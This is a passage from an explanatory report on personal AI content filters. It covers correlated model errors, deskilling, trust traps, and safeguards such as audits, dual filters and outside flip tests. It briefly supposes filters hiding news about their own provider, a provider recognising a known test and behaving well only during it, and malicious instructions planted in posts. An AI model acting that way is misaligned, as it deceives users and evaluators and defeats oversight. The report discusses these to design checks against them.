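Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. On HuggingFace, which publishes more about how each model works, sharing a basic design added nearly 8 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

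More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, people's filters may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. Shared mistakes are also a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade each other, each model overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

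They also simulated hiring, using language models to rank real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% had none. That 20% includes shared mistakes, like the story that all five friends miss, but also correct rejections, because the firms were all filling the same job and some applicants were unsuited to it.

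Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at predictions. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose answers had since become known. Each model gave a probability, and its error was

error = forecast − outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Between each pair of models, the errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

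These correlations are much less impressive than they look, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Imagine two programs that choose every forecast at random between 0 and 1, on questions where half the answers are yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each program's random forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

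Two random number generators would therefore look about as much like a single oracle as the three AI models did. A more useful finding is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so people who consulted all three would have overestimated it too.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at the time. The crowd moved slightly toward what the models would have predicted, but it was also moving toward the truth. After adjusting for the movement toward the truth, a 10-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points toward the models, which could easily be chance.

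This is weak evidence that people resist the models' influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, and it used the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the crowd was much more accurate than any of the three models. Unlike people under full delegation, the forecasters could read the news themselves.

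A third test, across five subject areas, suggests that people may have influenced the models rather than the reverse. Before ChatGPT, the crowd already tended to err on the same subjects as the models, which may have learned human biases from what people had written. With only five subjects, this is a hint at most. If this is right, a filter would often fail to correct its user's mistakes because it had learned to make the same ones.

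### Are some questions just hard for everyone?

The random forecasters show how much depends on the agreement expected from unrelated models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the whole field, including work that two of them helped write.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy ones right and 25% of the hard ones, so each is wrong 40% of the time. Someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions. In fact both are wrong on

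0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.75² = 28%,

although neither has any connection to the other.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer could also count as difficult. The apparent excess agreement shrank sharply, and some pairs of models went from agreeing far more than expected to agreeing slightly less than expected.

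But adjusting for question difficulty can hide real similarities between models. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if every model shares a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, which is implausible. Their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. The team also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming a link between models.

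Some of the evidence for monoculture remains after adjusting for difficulty. On HuggingFace, Jo and colleagues still found clusters of models, which corresponded more closely to who had made the models than to skill in particular subjects. For Helm, which contains less varied models, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or all alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the deviations of one group of models over 62 tasks, and 0.84 after adjusting for each task's difficulty. That adjustment is simpler than the one Jo and colleagues used, so it may not remove all of the effect of difficulty.

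*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests whether two models give the same wrong answer more often than expected. It estimates the expected rate for each question from all the other models, so a wrong answer that every model tends to give doesn't count as evidence of a special link between two of them.

That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether two models are related. But the five friends lose a story that all their filters miss, whatever the reason. The reason matters when they look for a remedy. Switching to another company's model may help if the filters share a flaw because one company made them all, but it won't help if the item is hard for every model.

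How much the friends lose also depends on how hard the item is for people. If nobody could have told that a document was forged, the friends lose nothing by relying on filters that couldn't tell either. They lose most when the filters block items that are easy for people but hard for every available model.

### What people see at a glance

Pictures and video contain many such items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This makes vision a common weakness, but it doesn't show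 that the models failed on the same pictures.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, came closer to testing that. Their 522 tasks ask what a picture or silent video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of them correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Models did worst on questions about people's intentions and social roles.

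The researchers sorted the models' failures into eleven causes, such as misjudging a size or missing a decisive clue. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. Some of this overlap comes from the tasks themselves, since a model that wrongly says a car will fit has probably misjudged a size. But models from different companies also sometimes give the same wrong answer. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, a company that helped to build the test, includes a photograph of horses pulling a plough by taut chains. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three attempts that the chains were slack. Elorian picked its examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

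Models do better when they can crop, enlarge and re-examine an image. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41% to 58% on a subset of the tasks, but it used about 42,000 tokens of reasoning on each. At the current price of its successor, Fable 5.2, that is about $1.70 per picture or clip, far too much for a filter that has to process hundreds a day. The models tested this way still misread depth as often as before.

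### Would people still have facts in common?

Critics of personalised media usually worry about the opposite, that people will see too little in common. If one person's filter shows football and house prices and another's shows climate research, neither may recognise what the other is talking about. When they disagree about a new law, they may be arguing from different facts.

If 1,000 news items appear in a day and two unrelated filters each pick 20, the two people will have an average of 0.4 items in common (20 × 20 / 1,000), compared with 20 for two readers of the same 20-item front page. Real filters would overlap more than this, because a war or an election interests many people. People also chose different newspapers long before they had filters, but they could see the front pages of rival papers at a newsstand. Private filters don't let people see what others are shown.

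Fragmentation also makes it harder for friends to catch what each other's filters miss. The calculation for five friends assumed that all five filters were looking for the same items. If only one friend follows the local hospital, only that friend's filter looks for news about it, and the group misses 10% of that news even if the filters' mistakes are independent.

The worries that filters will be too similar and that they will be too different can both be valid, because a filter's output depends on its policy and its model. Policies differ because people want different things, while the models may come from a few companies and have much the same weaknesses.

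| | Users have similar policies | Users have different policies |
|---|---|---|
| **Models err alike** | People see much the same things and miss the same things | People see different things but miss the same kinds of things |
| **Models err differently** | People see much the same things, and one person often catches what another missed | People see different things, and any two who follow the same subject can catch each other's misses |

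The top right cell combines both problems, and it seems the most likely outcome if most people write their own policies and choose among a few leading models.

For example, someone posts a silent video of new bollards on a narrow street, which leave too little room for a fire engine. Two neighbours use different filters, one set to cycling news and the other to house prices. Both would want to know about the bollards, and would notice the problem at once if they saw the video. But both filters' models misjudge the gap, treat the video as an ordinary street scene and hide it. Although the neighbours see mostly different news, neither learns that a fire engine can't get through.

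A study of fake portraits also found that models gave different verdicts but shared some difficulties. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 called 87% of them AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick called nearly all of them real. Two people whose filters ran on these models would get opposite impressions of how many profile pictures are fake. Yet 15 of the 19 models were worse at detecting ChatGPT's portraits than those from Google's Imagen 3, as people were in an earlier study. A forger could therefore get past more filters by using ChatGPT than by using Imagen 3.

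The verdicts also depended on the instructions. Each model was first given four labelled examples, and over six runs, five of them with different examples, about a quarter of its answers changed at least once. Some of that was random variation between runs. Gorecki and Hardt similarly found in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* that 50 language models resembled one another but that changing the prompt produced some variety. Two people who use the same model with different instructions may therefore catch some of each other's misses, mostly on borderline items. Different instructions are unlikely to help with something the model can't detect at all.

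People are more likely to notice where their filters differ than what they all miss. If one friend's filter labels a photograph as fake and another's doesn't, they can discover this by comparing screens, just as disagreements between the moderation models about hostile posts showed which posts were borderline. If every filter hides the same clip, comparing screens gives nobody a reason to look for it.

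## Would people lose the ability to check the filter?

Someone who suspects that every filter is hiding the same thing can still switch theirs off and look. That only helps if they have the skill to judge unfiltered material, feedback (a way to find out when they have judged wrongly), and an exit (the ability to manage without the filter). A person could lose any one of these and keep the others. Almost all the experiments so far are about skill, and their results conflict.

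### Four weeks of help with fake news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged some new items alone.

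The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the loss was on fake items.

Much of this drop may have been tiredness, or a habit of leaning on the chatbot that wore off between sessions, rather than a lost skill. A lost skill should also have shown at the start of each session, before any help that day, but the fall there was only 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from boredom with the task.

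The study suggests that the chatbot taught participants little. It explained why each fake was fake, but they didn't get better at spotting fakes. Even so, 18 of the 67 went from doubting the chatbot to saying that it had taught them. A filter would probably teach even less, because these participants at least had to make their own judgment before the chatbot gave its view.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) compared people who lost AI help with people who never had it. In three randomised trials with 1,222 participants, some had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fractions or reading questions, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. In the reading trial, people who had lost the AI got 76% of those problems right and skipped 8%, while people who never had it got 89% right and skipped 1%. In the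 larger and better controlled of the two fractions trials, people who had lost the AI got 71% right, compared with 77% for those who never had it, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for anyone to forget how to read, so the trials probably measured lost practice and willingness to make an effort more than lost ability. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. In the larger fractions trial, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers scored 65% once it was taken away, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference. Still, a filter that hides a post is like an AI that gives answers, because it makes the judgment for the user instead of helping them make it.

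A filter helps without anyone having to ask, and this convenience may further weaken people's ability to check it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the help ended.

### Doctors working without the AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after, when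 the doctors were using it for only some patients. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the software. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

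The later group of patients also included more men (45%, up from 38%). Men have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. The rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded. They didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

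A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
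|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than before.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still alternating between working with AI and without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, since it didn't help them. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Like the Polish study, it also lacked a group that never used AI,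 so experience gained over the months could have hidden some loss.

If the loss is real but temporary, someone who gave up their filter for a month might recover fully. But a person who turns it off for an evening to see what it has been hiding is more like the Polish doctors, and would be checking it when they were least able to.

### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises earlier research in which experts also showed this bias, and training and instructions failed to prevent it.

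In colonoscopy, the bias may begin with where doctors look. One experiment found that their gaze travelled less over the screen when the AI was on, as if they were waiting for a box to appear. Social pressure can also make it safer to agree with the AI. Allan Tucker, another of the experts the Science Media Centre quotes, imagines a doctor who overrules the AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. A private reader has nobody to answer to, but a parent who restored a post that a child's filter had hidden might feel the same pressure.

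van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, separate automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, which may be a good use of their time. *AI as Teammate* (2026) connects the two ideas. Each time someone leaves a task to the AI, the decision may be perfectly reasonable, but enough such decisions can wear away the skill. A filter's user might therefore never reach a point at which checking one more hidden post seemed worth the trouble.

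### Finding out that one was wrong

A person can keep all their skill and still stay wrong for years if no correction reaches them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, offer a simple model of this. They are researchers at Google DeepMind, and their paper is about how people's values keep up with a changing world, but the arithmetic works for any belief that can be put on a scale. They use φ (the Greek letter phi), which they call the epistemic filtering coefficient, for the share of a person's picture of the world that comes from the AI:

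what the person perceives = (1 − φ) × the truth + φ × the AI's model.

Suppose a flood would reach 100 homes in a town, the AI's model says 60, and φ is 0.9. The person perceives

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64.

People in the model gradually move toward what they perceive. So if the AI's model stays fixed and nothing else influences this person, they settle at 64 instead of the 100 they would have reached without the AI.

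The person is now 36 away from the truth but only 4 away from the AI. Someone who knew the right figure would disagree with the AI by 40 and might well stop trusting it. A filter can therefore come to seem accurate because it has moved its user's beliefs toward its own. In the model, people use an AI more when it agrees with them:

chance of using the AI = e^(−γd²),

where d is the gap between the person and the AI, and γ is how strongly disagreement puts people off. If γ is 0.001 (an invented figure), the chance is 20% when the gap is 40 and 98% when the gap is 4. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, because the person and the AI can drift away from the world together while the person goes on using it.

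In most of the paper the AI's model isn't fixed, because it learns from its user. This helps if the truth stands still, since the person gets there eventually. It helps much less if the truth moves. Suppose it moves by 1 point a month, an unfiltered person corrects half of their error each month, and the AI adopts whatever its user believes at once. The person then trails the truth by

1 / (0.5 × (1 − φ)) points.

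The error is 2 points with no filter, 20 points when φ is 0.9, and 200 points when φ is 0.99. With full delegation, φ would equal 1 and the error would grow without limit.

Nobody has measured φ for a real person, and a single number can't describe someone who sees the weather through a window but a distant war only through a filter. Still, the model suggests that the last bit of unfiltered contact reduces the error by far more than its share. Lowering φ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the error by 180 points, compared with 18 points for lowering it from 0.9 to 0.

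### Could a user still leave?

Switching a filter off takes a second. The difficulty is in living without it afterwards, or in moving to another one.

A filter that has learned from its user for years holds a detailed profile of them, and a new filter would have to start learning from scratch. People can easily copy the phrases they type into Bouncer and use them elsewhere, but a learned profile might be useless to another company's model, even if the provider handed it over.

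An outdated profile can also make it harder for a user to change. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the AI gradually updates its picture of the user while steering the user toward its existing picture. If the AI closes 5% of the remaining gap between its picture and the person each month, 54% of the gap (0.95¹²) is left a year after someone changes completely. Someone who quit gambling a year ago would still have a filter tuned more to their old habits than to their current ones. Some of the filter's effects would remain after they stopped using it, just as people who switched off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had shown them.

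Habit is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder and asking for help again more tempting. They didn't test this explanation. People may also come to doubt themselves. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times as AI became a normal part of their work. Their confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, and their confidence in checking the AI's answers fell from 85.7% to 68.1%. These drops don't show that people became less able, and the lower figures may have been more realistic. But people who doubt that they can check an answer have less reason to try.

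Other people's filters may be the hardest obstacle to avoid. AI agents already write and read a growing amount of what is on the web, as Tomašev and colleagues note. If most people had filters, senders would have a reason to write for the filters and to send far more, since most of it would never reach a person. Someone who gets 40 messages a day and gives each one 30 seconds needs 20 minutes to read them. If senders multiplied their output by ten, the same person would need more than three hours. Going without a filter would then be like going without a spam filter today, which is allowed but rare. This is a guess, but if it is right, no amount of personal discipline would make it practical to go without a filter.

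Switching filters might not help much. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two users who had no contact with each other but whose AI assistants learned from each other's output. When the assistants learned much faster from each other than from their users, they became alike and stopped matching their users.

### Isn't this like mental arithmetic?

Most people can no longer do long division quickly, and it doesn't matter, because they have calculators. Losing the ability to judge raw news may matter just as little. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison for doctors, using calculators and autopilots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the evidence for deskilling by AI is still thin, while meta-analyses of earlier technologies point against it. This argument seems right for much of what a filter does, such as deleting cryptocurrency spam, which nobody needs to practice.

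But calculators and autopilots are less alike than the comparison suggests. As Gan and Gan point out, American airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days to fly passengers. No regulator requires accountants to practice long division. A calculator gives everyone the same answer, and anyone who doubts it can check with a second calculator. When an autopilot meets conditions it can't handle, a pilot has to fly the aircraft.

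People who lack a skill can judge the tool that replaced it only if the tool's mistakes show in the result. A driver who can't read a map still knows whether the satnav got them to the right street, but someone who can't read Portuguese can't tell whether a translation from it is correct. Some of a filter's mistakes are easy to see, because anyone can look through a list of hidden posts and check whether they were about football. But deciding whether the filter was right to call an article misleading takes much the same skill as spotting the fault unaided.

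Not everyone needs to be able to check a filter, since outside testers could do it for the public. But the testers would have to learn how, and people who grow up with filters may never learn. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI help understood the code less well and were worse at finding faults in it.

Gan and Gan built a model of how much skill is worth keeping in an organisation that has an automated checker. The checker sometimes breaks down, so the organisation pays for its staff to stay in practice. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so a sensible organisation spends less on practice. The results below come from a simulation.

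| Checker | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Staff with no special training would catch about 13% of errors, so the organisation with the best checker has lost most of its skill. It is still better off, because even with the checker out of action a fifth of the time, it misses 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker.

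The bargain depends on noticing the failure, because the staff start retraining as soon as the checker breaks. A filter that went wrong might give no sign of it. If nobody retrains, and skill stays where it was when the failure began, the shares of errors missed are roughly

- best checker: 0.8 × 0.7% + 0.2 × 78.5% = 16.3%
- weakest checker: 0.8 × 13.2% + 0.2 × 25.0% = 15.6%

The better checker no longer has an advantage. Even this result overstates its value, because it assumes that people keep looking for errors as carefully as they can when a checker they trust reports none.

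## Which designs would reduce the risks?

A filter does the most harm when it fails and nobody notices. Most proposed safeguards try to make failures visible, and a few limit who can cause them. Almost nobody has tested these safeguards on real filters, so the case for each relies on small studies of feed controls and arithmetic.

### Collapsing posts instead of deleting them

A filter can collapse an unwanted post into a single line, such as "Hidden: rage politics", instead of deleting it. The user can then see that something was hidden and tap the line to open it. A log can keep the original of everything the filter hid, moved or rewrote, along with the rule and model version behind each decision.

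The line is most useful when it gives both the number of hidden items and the rule for hiding them. In the back treatment example, three favourable reports could mean anything from a 3% to a 99% chance that the treatment worked, depending on how the filter chose them. With the line "7 unfavourable reports hidden", the reader could work out which chance applied.

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) tried something similar on Bluesky. Ten people used three sets of controls. The fullest set marked hidden posts, explained why each remaining post appeared, and showed how much of the feed the user's rules were hiding. Six people didn't want numerical detail while reading, but the totals were popular, and one person said the total showed "what my feed actually is".

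Six participants noticed a fault by reading the feed, and each time the software had overdone what they asked for. One had marked a few food posts as preferred and then got little else. People can't notice a hidden post this way, because it isn't in the feed. Pilot's designers therefore required a closer match to hide a post by topic than to promote one. A stricter test for hiding removes fewer posts by mistake, but it also leaves more unwanted ones in the feed.

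Collapsed lines take up space, so a filter that hides most of a feed would leave a page full of them. They are also labels, so they may make the posts left open look more trustworthy than they are.

### How many hidden posts would someone have to check?

A log helps only if somebody reads it. Nobody will read all of it, but a user could inspect an audit sample, a random set of hidden items. Suppose 2% of hidden items should have been shown. The chance that n random items include none of these is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to be 0.05 or less, so

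n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3.

The user must therefore inspect 149 items, which takes about 25 minutes at ten seconds each.

| Share of hidden items that should have been shown | Items to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 45% | 6 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The error rate in the first row is roughly how often Gemini 3.5 was wrong when it flagged an ordinary Bluesky post. An audit would expose a filter that bad within a minute. Rare mistakes take far longer to find, and they can be the ones that matter, such as hiding a medicine recall along with a thousand pieces of spam.

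Finding one mistake doesn't show how common mistakes are. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, the user would need to check about 750 items (1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01²). The table also assumes that people recognise every mistake they see. Someone who recognises only half of them needs to check 299 items instead of 149.

The filter shouldn't choose the sample used to check it, because a filter that hides certain posts could leave them out of the sample too. A small separate program could draw items at random from what the platform sends, before the filter processes them. Even then, the sample can't include posts that the platform has stopped sending.

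### Who would do the checking?

Very few people would refine their filter's preferences unprompted, judging by a ten-day trial with 15 people. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension, described in *Compass*, that adjusts YouTube's feed of short videos to match what people say they want. One group was asked short questions while watching, such as whether they wanted more videos like this one, while the other had to open the controls themselves. People who were asked questions refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others, or about once for every seven people.

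A filter could use the same approach for audits. If it put five of the posts it had hidden back into the feed each day, marked as test items, the user would check 150 a month without setting time aside. But judging whether a post should have been hidden is harder than saying whether one likes a video, so people might tire of it sooner.

Users could also share the work of checking the filter. If it wrongly hides 2% of items for everybody, 149 people who each check one item have the same 95% chance of finding a mistake as one person who checks 149. Ten thousand users could do 10,000 checks a week with almost no effort from each, although pooling the results would reveal something about what each person reads.

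Pooled checks would be poor at catching manipulation aimed at a few people. Suppose 2% of everyone's hidden items are honest mistakes, and someone tampers with another 2% of the hidden items for 100 of the 10,000 users. Each week's checks would find about 200 honest mistakes and two cases of tampering, and nothing would distinguish those two from the mistakes.

### Filters from different providers

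A second filter from a different provider can catch some of the first one's mistakes, and it makes manipulation harder because a dishonest provider controls only one of the two. Both filters would assess every post, and the screen would show where they disagreed. If one filter hid a story about its own provider and the other didn't, the user would have a reason to look into why.

At the error rates from the Bluesky test, someone who sees 200 posts a day through one filter like Gemini 3.5 would lose about 1,100 acceptable posts a year. If two such filters made mistakes independently and a post were hidden only when both flagged it, the loss would fall to about 17. The user would have to judge the roughly eight posts a day on which the filters disagreed. Requiring both filters to agree would also reduce the share of rule-breaking posts caught from 67% to 44%.

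Real models often make the same mistakes, so the actual benefit would be smaller, and there would be none where both models have the same blind spot. Running two models would double the computing bill, which is affordable if the models are small. Ordinary code should compare the verdicts, because an AI model that merged the two feeds would itself be a single filter and could hide the disagreements.

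### Recording where evidence came from

Under full delegation, the user also needs to know which sources the filter consulted. *Recommender Systems Should Move Beyond Platform-Centric Ranking toward Personal Agent-Mediated Recommendation* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a personal AI agent that gathers evidence from many places. If the user wanted a quiet vegetarian dinner near Shinjuku after 9pm, the agent might ask a booking service only about free tables, a local friend only about the atmosphere, and a vegetarian group only about the food. The agent would record each source, what it told that source, what the source answered, and where the answers conflicted. The user could then change the agent's rules, for instance by telling it to trust friends over services full of ads.

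Yuan and colleagues tested part of the idea on 200 restaurant searches built from Yelp data. Each search had ten candidates and only one correct answer. Some of the wrong candidates had high ratings but didn't meet a condition of the request. GPT-5.4 ranked the candidates in every row of the table except the first. The exposure score measures how much the agent revealed about the user.

| Evidence used | Details given to sources | Right restaurant in the top three | Exposure score |
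|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's own ranking | none | 23% | – |
| Platform's data, ranked by GPT-5.4 | none | 67.5% | – |
| All five sources | all | 69% | 68.2 |
| Three selected sources | all | 71.5% | 37.7 |
| All five sources | limited | 70.5% | 14.9 |
| Three selected sources | limited | 74% | 8.8 |

Random guessing would have scored 30%. The AI model produced most of the improvement, and the best version of the agent found only 13 more restaurants than the same model using the platform's data alone. Yuan and colleagues caution that such small differences may not be reliable. The sources were simulated, and no real users took part.

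The results for privacy and record-keeping were clearer. Two versions limited what the agent disclosed, which cut exposure by more than three quarters with no visible loss of accuracy. About 97% of the records in those versions passed a check that the researchers had defined in advance. None passed in the versions that disclosed everything, presumably because the check covers disclosure.

A valid record shows what the agent did, but it has no entry for a source the agent never consulted. Yuan and colleagues suggest testing for dependence on a source by removing it and seeing whether the recommendation changes. They also want records to show who benefits from a claim and whether the sources are independent. Forethought's similar proposal, provenance tracing, would use software to follow each claim through its citations to the original evidence and detect sources that merely cite one another.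 Five articles that repeat one press release would then count as one source.

### A filter that nobody else can change

If a filter runs on the user's own device, the provider can't suddenly alter it for one person, and a court can't obtain records that the provider never had. The user has to be able to freeze both the software and the model, since automatic updates could change either.

Freezing a filter also keeps outside test results valid for longer. A tester can publish a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and users can check that theirs matches. In the earlier example, a user's confidence in a filter fell from 95% to 46% over two years of possible bad updates, a decline that freezing the filter would stop.

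According to Imbue's *Bouncer leveraging local compute to detect AI slop*, the iPhone version of Bouncer can already classify posts on the device with a small model, Gemma 4 E2B. Detecting AI-written text took a separate model made up of 4 billion numbers, called parameters. Stored at four bits each, these take up 2 gigabytes, about the limit for the newest iPhones. Imbue also didn't think users could reasonably download both models.

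Running a model locally doesn't protect users from a bias that its developer trained into it, a malicious instruction in a post, or a blind spot it shares with other models. If the model is never updated, it also won't recognise new scams and may label real news as false if the events happened after its training. A sensible compromise is to let users delay an update until outsiders have tested it.

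Users also need to be able to read the policy they are freezing. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a settings page that lists every plain-language instruction the user has given, with buttons to strengthen, weaken or change each one. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes an "intent layer", a profile that the user can read, correct and take to another service. It would hold lasting wishes as well as temporary ones, such as avoiding emotionally intense material this week.

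The intent layer is an untested proposal, and it has drawbacks. A readable profile of someone's whole life is more revealing than anything a single platform holds. Portability is of little use if the user can't withdraw access from a service that already has a copy. The profile would probably also need several forms, with ordinary language for the user and numerical data for the software. A user could then approve a sentence while the filter acted on numbers that didn't quite match it.

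Pilot avoids most of that gap. A language model turns a request into rules, the user accepts or rejects them, and ordinary code ranks the posts, so the same rules and posts always give the same feed. But rules that match exact words are crude, and one participant emptied the feed by excluding a dietary term. Matching by meaning brought the posts back, but it depends on topic tags that a language model assigns, and the user can't fully check those tags by reading the rule.

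### Tests by outsiders

Forethought suggests "flip tests" for bias toward the company that made a model. The tester takes a scenario, changes only which organisation it concerns, and compares the results. To test a filter, a tester could write two versions of 500 fictional news stories about unsafe products, one naming the filter's provider and the other naming a rival.

Suppose the filter treats both versions alike in 450 cases. In 40 of the other 50, it hides only the story about its provider, and in 10 it hides only the story about the rival. An unbiased filter should split those 50 about evenly, and the chance that it would hide only the provider's story in 40 or more of them is about 1 in 84,000. At 1,000 tokens per story, the test would use a million tokens, which would cost at most $50 even at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

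The stories have to be fictional, because if the tester swapped the names in a report of a real recall, one version would be false and a good filter might rightly treat it differently. The test would therefore miss a bias that affects only particular real events. A provider could also recognise a well-known test and behave well during it, so Forethought recommends varying the methods. The same approach can test for flattery if the tester changes the user's apparent views instead of the company's name.

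Forethought expects that few people would look up the results themselves, but journalists might, and developers could use the scores to improve their models. Early legal tests of AI agents are limited. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* uses 47 hand-picked scenarios, tests a stand-in instead of a real product, and relies on an AI judge whose consistency nobody has measured. Its developers warn against treating the pass rates as general evidence.

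### Sources the filter never touches

Test results have to reach the user without passing through the filter, perhaps by radio, in conversation, or on a few chosen websites opened on a device without the filter. Telling the filter to let certain publications through unaltered is more convenient, but the user then depends on it to follow that instruction.

Reading one source outside the filter helps a good deal. In the earlier example of the unsafe product, a person who relied only on the filter had a 100% chance of missing a story it hid. Reading one of the five news sources directly would cut that chance to 50%, and reading two would cut it to 25%. In the previous section's feedback model, a little unfiltered contact also removed most of the error, though neither calculation is evidence about real readers.

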